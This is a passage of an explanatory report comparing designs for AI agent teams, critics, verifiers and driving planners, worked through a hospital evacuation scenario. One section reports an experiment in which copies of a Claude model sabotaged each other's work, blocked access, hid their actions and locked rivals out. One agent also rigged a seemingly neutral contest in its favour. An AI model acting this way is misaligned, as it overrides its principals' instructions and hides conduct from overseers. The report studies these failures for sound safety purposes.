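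Naming the expert raised the score by 7 to 12 points on four of the five tests. However, the researchers picked the expert for each question by looking at how the models had performed on it, which a hospital couldn't do in advance. Another experiment is closer to what a hospital would know, such as which specialist has read the fleet records. Four agents ranked candidates for student president, and each had private information about one candidate. When the agents didn't know who had which information, the team's error was 66% higher than that of a single agent with all the information. When the researchers told them who had what, the excess fell to 17%, though both figures are uncertain by about 17 points. The same help made almost no difference on the Moon task.

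The main problem was compromise. Agents often proposed a position halfway between the expert's and their own, and teams that did this more had larger errors on the Moon and student president tasks. Compromise is especially dangerous with a hard constraint. If the fleet specialist gives a limit of two ventilated patients per wave and the other agents propose four, a compromise of three leaves one patient without a ventilator. The coordinator should never put such a limit to a vote.

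Compromise did limit the harm from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the team's result got only slightly worse. But the loss of expertise increased as teams grew from two to four to eight agents, so adding more agents to the discussion is unlikely to help an expert.

### Copies that make the same choice

Agents that run on the same model may agree only because they have the same tendencies, so their agreement is weak evidence that a plan is right. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their copy of the code the same name. In another, the agents could choose any impressive project, and over half picked one of two kinds.

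Identical choices can also exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million and accepted 117. If every ward used a copy of the same planner, the copies might all request the same ambulance at once and keep asking.

Working in parallel did less harm when no agent depended on another's results. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. Mythos Preview agents working this way found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But the separate agents had to concentrate on certain parts of the code, and about half of the flaws the team found were elsewhere. Within those parts, the two groups found similar numbers of flaws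 per token.

Groups of 10 to 80 agents had much more trouble building one fantasy game together over 12 hours, and the model generations failed in different ways:

- Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and they abandoned most of them.
- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely by keeping to their own files.
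- Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

All the games were poor. Giving the agents roles, or making one chief executive, made little difference. Agents keeping to separate files would be risky in an evacuation, because somebody has to compare the patient list with the fleet list.

### Goals that cannot all be met

Specialists can also obstruct each other when each does its own job well. Suppose the hospital's developers score the clinical specialist on quality of care, so it sends the four ventilated patients to a specialist centre. The round trip takes 90 minutes instead of an hour. In three hours, the two ambulances with ventilators then have time for only two trips each, and the fleet can move 10 patients instead of 12.

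Now suppose the developers score the fleet specialist on how well it prepares for a breakdown, so it keeps one of the ordinary ambulances in reserve. The ambulances with ventilators still make four trips between them, and the other ordinary ambulance makes three. Both specialists improve their own scores, but the joint plan moves only 7 patients instead of 12.

Neither score measures how many patients are left behind. The developers could fix this by adding a hard constraint that all 12 patients must be evacuated. Because there are no spare trips, the coordinator would then have to refuse both requests, and it needs the authority to do so.

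Anthropic tested what happens when nobody has that authority. Three copies of one Claude model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. They soon treated each other's changes as deliberate interference and began to disrupt each other's work, block each other's access and hide what they were doing.

Each model went through 120 episodes of up to four hours. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out, or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of these runs, the agents explained their conflicting instructions, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to decide. But the more capable models weren't always more restrained, since Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents sometimes shut the others out before making peace.

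A truce between agents can still be bad for the people who instructed them. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest to choose the language, and the losers gave up their assignments. One agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured its own language.

The experiment made conflict unavoidable and gave the agents wide control over a shared computer. A specialist that can only send reports would have far fewer ways to obstruct a colleague. But the hospital can't wait for its agents to negotiate, because runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours and the entire evacuation has to finish in three hours.

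### Deciding who has precedence

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew received opposite instructions from two sources. All 71 people on board died. Both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system, which works out separate manoeuvres for the two crews, so that one climbs while the other descends. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, gives the sequence (in UTC):

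- 21:34:49: The air traffic controller tells the crew of the Tupolev, a passenger jet, to descend.
- 21:34:56: The onboard systems tell the Tupolev's crew to climb and the crew of the Boeing, a cargo jet, to descend. The Tupolev's copilot points out the conflict, but the commander replies that the controller is guiding them down.
- 21:35:03: The controller repeats the instruction to descend.
- 21:35:19: The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending, but the controller is busy at another screen.
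- 21:35:32: The aircraft collide.

Both crews followed their training. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first, while the Boeing operator's manual put the onboard system first. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, describes the international rules and the manuals based on them as "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". It also blames the Swiss air traffic service for allowing one controller to work alone at night.

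Either rule would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. Under the Tupolev crew's rule, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The investigators recommended giving the onboard system priority because it acts only when other safeguards have failed and there may be no time to ask the controller. A similar conflict had already happened in Japan in January 2001, when one crew followed a controller and another followed its onboard system. The aircraft narrowly avoided a collision, but nine people were seriously injured.

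The hospital needs a similar rule before an emergency begins. If the coordinator's plan puts a ventilated patient in ambulance 3, but the crew checks the equipment and finds that the ambulance's ventilator has failed, that finding should override the plan. Every agent and crew has to follow the same rule, and the coordinator has to be told about the change immediately so that it doesn't repeat the old instruction. After Überlingen, investigators recommended a similar safeguard for aviation, in which the onboard system automatically sends its instructions to the controller.

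## Can critics and verifiers catch a team's mistakes?

Critics and verifiers can check a plan, such as a hospital evacuation, before anyone acts on it. A verifier catches every breach of the rules it is given, but it can't check anything else. Critics can look for any kind of fault, but they miss many, and several critics often miss the same ones.

### Five ways to check a plan

| Design | What it can detect | Who decides when opinions differ |
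|---|---|---|
| Self-review: the planner rereads its own plan | Slips, such as a patient listed twice | The planner |
| Separate critic: another model, or the same model in a new session | Faults that show up in whatever the critic can read | The coordinator, unless the critic has a veto |
| Debate: agents argue for and against the plan | Weak arguments, and facts that one side has reason to expose | A judge, either a person or a model |
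| Advisers: several models comment and one agent acts | Problems with the next action, seen from several angles | The agent that acts |
| Verifier or solver: a program tests the plan or computes it | Any breach of a formally stated constraint | The program |

Access to information limits all five designs. To catch the ventilator error, a critic has to open the fleet records, or at least ask about the equipment.

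Debate gives one side a reason to question the other, but the judge still has to recognise the right answer. Telling one agent to argue against the rest had mixed results in the hidden-profile tests.

The rule for combining critics' verdicts matters as much as the critics themselves. Suppose each of two critics misses 10% of faulty plans and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either critic can block a plan, only 1% of faulty plans get through, but nearly 10% of sound ones are blocked. If both must object to block a plan, they block 0.25% of sound plans but let through 19% of faulty ones. A hospital would normally choose the first rule for hard constraints, although each false alarm takes time, and there is none to spare in the evacuation.

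### How much does a second reviewer find?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared several kinds of reviewer on 30 pieces of software work, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written all 30 pieces, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts but no safety-critical plans. The reviewers were general models, not trained specialists.

Starting a new session made little difference to how well Claude reviewed its own work. Its F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that match a planted error, was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a new one. The gain was not significant. In an earlier study by the same author, a second round of review increased false alarms by 62% without finding more errors.

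Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence from Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

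The records also lack raw model output for the Claude sessions, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain. Even so, the best pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors, so a hospital shouldn't treat two approvals as proof that a plan is safe.

### Drexler's case for separate roles

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes a more general argument for separating the agents that propose plans from those that check them. Drexler argues that a collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task, could have the same abilities as the single, very capable agent with its own goals that much writing on AI safety imagines. Services can compete with and check each other, which is harder to arrange inside one agent.

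In 2023, Drexler developed this into the "open agency" model. Several models propose plans, different critics help people choose between them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with fixed budgets and schedules. Independent monitors watch the results so that people can revise the plan. Because the proposers have to write down their plans for others to use, people can also inspect those plans.

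This argument supports separate roles but doesn't require specialists. Drexler says that one highly capable model could fill any or all of the roles. He also accepts a single agent for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving, and recommends open agencies for work that combines many skills over time, such as building a factory. An evacuation has features of both, since it needs several skills and has to finish in three hours.

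The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised three objections to the original proposal in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019):

- Many complex tasks don't split into separate parts. Ngo had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing about them, and doubted that separate services could share that work.
- If many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to merge them into one system.
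- Something has to combine the services. An overseer that can do this for any task needs broad knowledge and long-term planning, so it could itself become the dangerous agent.

The first objection is strong against dividing up an evacuation schedule, as the losses in the Minecraft planning tests suggest. It is weaker against adding a critic, because the critic can read the whole plan and all the records behind it. The third objection applies directly to the coordinator, which sees every report and gives the orders. Drexler would presumably answer that the coordinator's work should be divided as well, but then the first objection would apply again.

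Drexler's proposal also relies on the critics being independent. If they share the planner's blind spots, separating their roles adds much less protection.

### Propose, check, revise

A verifier avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a model's judgement. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known way to combine language models with verifiers. The language model generates plans, and outside programs determine which are acceptable.

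Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the idea on travel and meeting schedules. Their loop works as follows:

1. The model receives the problem and writes a plan.
2. A program checks that the plan is in a readable format.
3. Other programs each check one kind of constraint. For a trip through several cities, one checks the length of each stay, another the flights, and a third whether the traveller is in the right city for each event.
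4. If any check fails, a controller collects the violations and sends them back to the model with its previous plan.
5. The model revises the plan. The loop ends when every check passes or after ten rounds.

| Task | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Trip through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% |
| Meeting friends | 49.1% | 59.8% |
| Finding a free time slot | 56.1% | 83.3% |

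The loop allowed up to ten attempts, so this isn't an equal-budget comparison. The larger safety benefit is in how the system fails, because receiving no plan is safer for a hospital than receiving a wrong one. On the multi-city trips, GPT-4o alone gave a wrong plan about 97% of the time. In the loop, it produced no approved plan for 60% of the trips, and every plan it returned had passed the checks.

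A critic that makes mistakes would not give the same protection. Suppose 5% of a planner's attempts are valid, and a critic approves 10% of faulty plans and rejects 5% of valid ones. In each round, the critic approves a valid plan with probability 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and a faulty one with probability 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. If the rounds are independent, two thirds of the plans that pass are faulty. If 40% of the planner's attempts are valid, the share falls to about 14%.

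The loop also can't show that a problem is impossible. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the verifier makes the system sound (it never approves an invalid plan), but completeness (finding a valid plan if there is one) depends on the model's suggestions. If one of the hospital's two ventilators breaks, no valid plan exists. Ten failed attempts wouldn't prove that, but a solver that searches every possibility could.

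Some of the original argument is now out of date. Kambhampati and colleagues claimed that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves. In their tests, GPT-4 did worse on a colouring puzzle when it criticised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct answers and moved on to wrong ones. None of their six models solved more than 4.3% of the problems in Mystery Blocksworld, a block-stacking test with misleading names. In more recent tests described below, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of such problems alone.

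A verifier is still useful with better models, since a model that succeeds 97% of the time still fails three times in 100. Better models may also benefit more from its feedback. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, seemed to gain more from a verifier's feedback than older models did.

### When a solver makes the plan

In another design, the language model describes the problem formally and a conventional program does the planning. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a team this way in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Its coordinator turns a plain-language request into a structured summary and then into PDDL, the formal planning language that Hive also uses. A solver then looks for a plan, and a validator reports any errors.

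The coordinator then picks an agent to repair the formal description, up to four times. One agent fixes syntax, another checks the order of events, and a third looks for constraints missing from the original request. A "dynamic" agent receives new instructions each time. All of them run on the same model, so they are role-only specialists. Finally, a language model translates the solver's plan back into ordinary language.

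La Malfa and colleagues compared the team with a single model that wrote the plan itself. They ran 50 problems of each kind three times, and none of the problems was safety-critical.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 team with solver | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash team with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
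| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics with disguised names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

The solver greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on the first four tasks, which need long sequences of actions. It made almost no difference to Gemini, which already solved nearly all of them. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the team scored 68%, while Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 76%. The benefit therefore depends on the model, and a hospital would have to test the combination it plans to use.

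The agents' different roles may have mattered less than the solver. In a test with GPT-5-mini, removing the dynamic agent barely changed the success rate, although the team then needed more repairs.

### A valid plan for the wrong problem

GPT-5.4's trip-planning results show the main weakness of formal checking. The team solved 3.3% of the problems and the model alone solved 5.3%, a difference of about three attempts in 150. Both rates are very low for a model that did well on the other scheduling tasks, so La Malfa and colleagues examined the problems by hand.

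The benchmark counts a travel day as a day in both cities. If a traveller flies from Paris to Rome on day 3, that day counts towards both stays. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only towards Paris. If GPT-5.4 did the same, it gave the solver the wrong rule, and the solver produced a plan that was correct under that rule but not under the benchmark's, so more solving time would not have helped.

Gundawar and colleagues avoided this problem on the same benchmark because their verifier used the benchmark's own code. The verifier's feedback included the official way of counting days, which may be one reason the loop helped GPT-4o so much. A hospital has no official code of this kind, so somebody has to write its rules down.

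Even if a language model writes the checks, the formal statement may still leave something out, such as the ambulances' equipment. Gundawar and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo could write checks that, after small corrections, were as good as the benchmark's, but they had the official versions for comparison.

The hospital can reduce the risk by testing the verifier on plans its staff know are bad, such as one that sends a ventilated patient in an ordinary ambulance. If the verifier accepts such a plan, its description of the fleet is incomplete. This test only finds omissions that somebody has thought of. The hospital also needs to check the translation of the final plan back into ordinary language, because the verifier checks only the formal version.

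A language model used to compare the plan with the original request has the same problems as a critic. La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to mark the answers. When it marked the same set of GPT-5.4 plans three times, the measured success rate varied by up to 12 percentage points.

### Several advisers and one agent that acts

*Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes Fusion-MoA, a system built for assistants in cars. One model, the executor, sees the full history of the task, makes every decision and takes every action. It writes a memo at the start of a task, periodically during it, and whenever it seems to be repeating itself. The memo gives the executor's next step, the facts behind that step and any open questions.

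Three other models read the memo, the user's latest request and the result of the last action. One suggests a small improvement, another looks for a different approach, and the third checks the step against the requirements. The memo and reviews must be ready within two minutes. The executor then accepts or ignores the advice.

Fusion-MoA solved 78 of 89 command-line tasks, and the executor alone solved 62. The tasks were not safety-critical. The comparison isn't fair, because Yang and colleagues reran Fusion-MoA with more time on tasks it hadn't solved within the limit, while the executor alone had one run per task within the original limits.

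From the logs, the advice also seems to have had little direct effect. In 449 of the 472 usable reviews, the adviser gave a standard reply meaning that it had nothing to add. The advisers proposed a different step in only 12 rounds, and the executor followed part of the advice in two of them. Those two rounds were in different tasks, so the advice is unlikely to explain most of the 16 extra successes. Writing the memo and having extra time may each have helped the executor, but no experiment separated these effects.

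The design prevents two agents from giving conflicting orders, the problem that occurred over Überlingen. But the executor can still ignore a correct warning, and an adviser that sees only the last exchange may not have the facts to give one. For an evacuation, the hospital could keep the single acting agent and let a verifier block any order that breaks a hard constraint.

Yang and colleagues chose the advisers in advance, so Fusion-MoA doesn't assemble a team for each task. They suggest adding models trained on a particular field, such as vehicles, but haven't tested any.

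### Why two critics are worth less than two

The earlier calculation, in which two critics jointly miss 1% of faults, assumed that their mistakes are independent. Suppose each misses a fault with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If two critics each miss 10% of faults (p = 0.10) and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the probability that both miss a given fault is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037. Together they miss 3.7% of faults, nearly four times the 1% that independent critics would miss.

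Software engineers faced this problem before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the computer chooses among their outputs by vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, then ran each program on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict. Although the programmers worked separately, many of them found the same parts of the problem hard.

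Language models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

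Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between models that judge which of two answers is better. They estimate how much independent evidence n judges provide with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Hossain and colleagues' main group consisted of ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two sets of instructions. The average correlation between the judges was 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The formula behind these estimates measures lost information, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

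*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) covers 18 models from six families and links stronger dependence to judges that approve too much. In a hospital, the critics most likely to agree would also be more likely to pass a bad plan. Letting critics read each other's verdicts could make this worse, since models tend to defer to a majority.

### Are critics from different developers more independent?

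Judges from different model families sometimes make more independent errors than judges from the same family, but the difference can be small. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data and found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel still did better than any single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge at deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

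With the newest models, there is even less reason to rely on using models from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The average for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 0.56. With a correlation of 0.56, if two critics each miss 10% of faults, about 6% of faults would get past both.

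Different models also tend to make similar errors when they forecast events. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A weaker critic can sometimes be the better second opinion. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Suppose a hospital's first critic misses 10% of faults. The hospital can add a second strong critic that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.42, or a weak one that misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.07. By the general form of the equation above, both critics would miss 4.8% of faults in the strong pair and 4.0% in the mixed pair.

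The weak critic would probably raise more false alarms, however, and it helps less in a majority vote. On one of the two datasets, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of 11 judges.

None of these studies measured specialists trained for different parts of a safety-critical plan. Such specialists may share fewer errors, but Knight and Leveson's result suggests that working separately doesn't guarantee this. Giving a critic different information is a safer way to make it independent than choosing a model from a different developer. A critic that reads the fleet records can catch the ventilator error even if it runs on the same model as the planner. Ten critics from different companies could all miss the error if they read only "four ambulances are available".

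For the same reason, the hospital should not rely on the critics' agreement alone when a mistake would be serious. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a similar rule for panels of judges that check facts. When the judges accept a claim but the risk of a shared error is high, the system compares the claim with outside evidence. In the evacuation, that evidence could come from a call to the ambulance crew.

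## Do modular planners drive more safely than end-to-end models?

Neither simulations nor crash records show whether modular planners or end-to-end models are safer when everything else is equal. Engineers have compared the two designs for longer in driving than in any other safety-critical planning problem. A simple rule-based planner beat several learned ones in simulation in 2023, but end-to-end models have improved a great deal since.

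### Fixed modules and single networks

A modular pipeline for driving has four stages:

- Perception turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects with their positions and speeds.
- Prediction estimates where each object will move in the next few seconds.
- Planning chooses a trajectory, which is the car's path and its speed along that path.
- Control turns the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking.

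An end-to-end model replaces most or all of this chain with one neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or steering commands. Like a generalist model, it makes the whole plan itself, but its developers train it mainly to drive.

Many systems are hybrids. UniAD, a research model from 2023, has distinct parts for perception, prediction and planning, but its developers trained them together as one network. *Lao Siji* (2026) therefore places UniAD in the "modular" family within end-to-end driving. Other hybrids combine a learned planner with hand-written rules.

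These designs run the same modules in the same order on every trip rather than assembling a team for each task. Engineers define and test the interfaces between modules long before the car drives near pedestrians. Evidence from driving can therefore show what gets lost between specialised modules, but not whether a coordinator can pick the right ones for an unfamiliar task.

### How an error passes through an interface

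Suppose the prediction module estimates that a pedestrian at the kerb has a 70% chance of staying there and a 30% chance of stepping into the road. If the interface passes on only the most likely path, the planner receives "standing still" and keeps the car at 13 metres per second (about 47 km/h).

The pedestrian then steps out 10 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² and we ignore reaction time, it needs

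v² / (2a) = 13² / 12 ≈ 14 metres

to stop. It therefore hits the pedestrian at √(13² − 2 × 6 × 10) = 7 metres per second, or about 25 km/h. If the planner had known about both paths, it could have slowed to 8 metres per second beforehand and stopped in just over 5 metres.

The prediction module output the most likely path, as designed, but its message, like the hospital's fleet report, omitted the fact that mattered.

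Real planners have used interfaces this narrow. The main planner in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) assumes that every road user will keep the same speed and direction for eight seconds, so it predicts that a person standing at the kerb will stay there. Removing even this crude forecast lowered the planner's score in simulated driving from 92 to 86 out of 100.

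One remedy is a wider interface that carries several paths with their probabilities, though it still covers only what its designers foresaw.

Joint training goes further by replacing the fixed fields between the parts with embeddings, which are long lists of learned numbers. When the final trajectory is bad, training traces the error back through planning and prediction to perception, and adjusts all three. The prediction part can then learn to pass on the risk at the kerb because it affects the driving, even if no engineer has defined a field for it. In a post quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gives this as a reason for end-to-end models and calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined".

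The drawback of embeddings is that engineers can't read them the way they can read "pedestrian, 70% likely to stay". Replacing one part also becomes harder, because the others have learned to rely on its particular numbers. Elluswamy himself said that Tesla's old modular approach was "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

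Developers can make end-to-end models easier to inspect. Futu News reports that Tesla's network also produces a 3D reconstruction of the scene and explanations in ordinary language. These help engineers, but an explanation may not match the information that determined the steering. The robotaxi company Waymo describes a compromise in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The components of its system exchange embeddings and train together, but they also output readable lists of objects and road features, which other software can check.

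Neither design can predict the movements of someone the sensors haven't detected. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The child had minor injuries.

### The 2023 result for simple rules

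Dauner's team tested planners in nuPlan, a simulator that draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In an open-loop test, the simulator replays a recording and measures how closely the planner's proposed path matches the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the car, so each decision affects the situation it faces next.

The simplest planner was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old for following the vehicle ahead. It sets the car's acceleration to

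a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²],

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* the safety margin, and δ a constant that the developer chooses. Suppose δ is 4 and the car is at half its target speed. With a gap of twice the safety margin, the car accelerates at 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69 of the maximum. With a gap of half the margin, the result is 1 − 0.06 − 4 = −3.06, so the car brakes hard.

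Dauner and colleagues built a better planner, PDM-Closed, on top of this rule. It applies the rule at five target speeds and three positions in the lane, which gives 15 possible trajectories. It simulates each trajectory for four seconds and picks the one that scores best on traffic rules, progress and comfort. If even the best one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

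The table gives scores out of 100 on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. "Reactive" means the other vehicles respond to the car, and "replayed" means they repeat their recorded movements.

| Planner | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, replayed | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 |
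| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |

The closed-loop score combines progress, comfort and heavy penalties for collisions, so it isn't a collision rate. A hybrid that let a learned model adjust only the later part of the trajectory kept the reactive score of 92. When the learned model could also adjust the first two seconds, the score fell to 58.

The nuPlan comparison tested planning modules rather than complete driving systems. The simulator gave every planner the exact positions of other road users, so there were no perception errors. PDM-Closed also chose its trajectories with a formula much like nuPlan's own scoring, and it never changed lanes.

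*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by the simulator's developers, points out another problem. The reactive traffic follows a rule similar to IDM, which may favour an IDM planner. However, IDM also narrowly beat PlanCNN in replayed traffic, so this can't fully explain its lead.

### Why open-loop scores mislead

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score although it received no information about other road users. It only extended the car's motion along the lane, which is what human drivers do most of the time. An open-loop test gives this a high score, and barely lowers the score if the planner would have hit a stopped car.

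An open-loop test also hides how errors accumulate. If a planner drifts 20 cm to the right, the replay puts the car back where the human driver was. On a real road, the planner makes its next decision from 20 cm off course, and the car may soon reach a position that wasn't in the training data. In one of Dauner and colleagues' examples, PDM-Open drifted off the road this way.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer systems. Across seven methods, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance (ρ = −0.36, p = 0.43). UniAD's paths were the closest to the human's, but it had the second-worst closed-loop score.

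A newer open-loop test, NAVSIM, also penalises collisions and leaving the road. Its overall score matched the closed-loop ranking of eight methods much better (ρ = 0.90), although its collision measure alone did not (ρ = 0.45). Eight methods are too few to justify skipping closed-loop tests.

### Closed-loop results since then

Much recent work uses Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the driving simulator CARLA. Each route is about 150 metres long and contains one dangerous situation. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits another vehicle but finishes the route without further violations scores 60. The success rate counts only routes that the car completes without any violation.

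| Model | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| SafeDrive | 66.8 | 42.4% |
| SimLingo | 86.0 | 67.3% |
| TF++ with VLAAD-MIL | 87.0 | 72.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 89.2 | 70.0% |

Wang and colleagues compiled most of these results, and the TF++ scores come from *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). Even the best models failed on more than a quarter of the routes, which are in simulated towns the models had already seen in training.

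UniAD's low score doesn't show that distinct modules are a bad idea, because UniAD is the oldest model in the table and many early models learned from a weaker expert program than TF++ and SimLingo did. The stronger expert, PDM-Lite, is a rule-based planner that reads the exact positions of other road users from the simulator, and it scores 97.0. Rule-based planners still do very well with perfect perception, as they did in 2023, but a real car doesn't have that.

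The driving score also isn't a pure measure of safety. SafeDrive had the best collision result of the eight methods on NAVSIM but ranked fifth in driving score on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores measures slow driving separately, so the cause is uncertain. In the older version, each instance of slow driving multiplies the score by 0.70, so two instances reduce a perfect score of 100 to 49, which is lower than the score for hitting a vehicle once.

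Separate collision counts are more useful for assessing safety, but they also need context. In *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026), one configuration with a driving score of 65.5 reduced vehicle collisions from 0.66 to 0.42 per route, but the car got stuck on 42 routes. On 26 of them, one output of the network kept the brake on while another signalled the car to move. Some of the drop in collisions may therefore come from cars standing still. The deadlock also shows that parts of a single network can conflict, much like badly coordinated agents.

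All the models in the table are end-to-end in some form, so the results can't show how a conventional modular pipeline would perform with the same sensors on the same routes.

### What the operators have chosen

Waymo started with many small modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for recognising green lights. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this design "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain. Waymo now uses fewer, larger models and an independent layer that checks each proposed trajectory. A vision-language model, which can interpret unusual scenes such as a police officer's hand signals, gives hints to the driving system. Waymo found such models too slow and too weak at spatial judgement to control the car themselves.

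Tesla went further and replaced its modular code with an end-to-end network. Elluswamy mainly argues that developers can't easily write down every value judgement in driving. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, one of his examples is whether to drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid it. A network can learn such choices from human drivers, though it may learn their bad habits too. The British company Wayve also trains a single network for the whole driving task, and argues that this approach adapts more easily to new cities.

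Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems, argued in 2023 that end-to-end systems might soon drive for a few hours between failures, but that each further tenfold improvement would be harder than the last. End-to-end systems have improved since then, but rare events remain the main difficulty for every design. Mobileye, Waymo and Tesla all have a commercial interest in the argument. The dispute is also no longer between purely modular and purely end-to-end designs, since Waymo trains its components together and Tesla's network produces readable intermediate results.

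### Why crash rates don't settle the question

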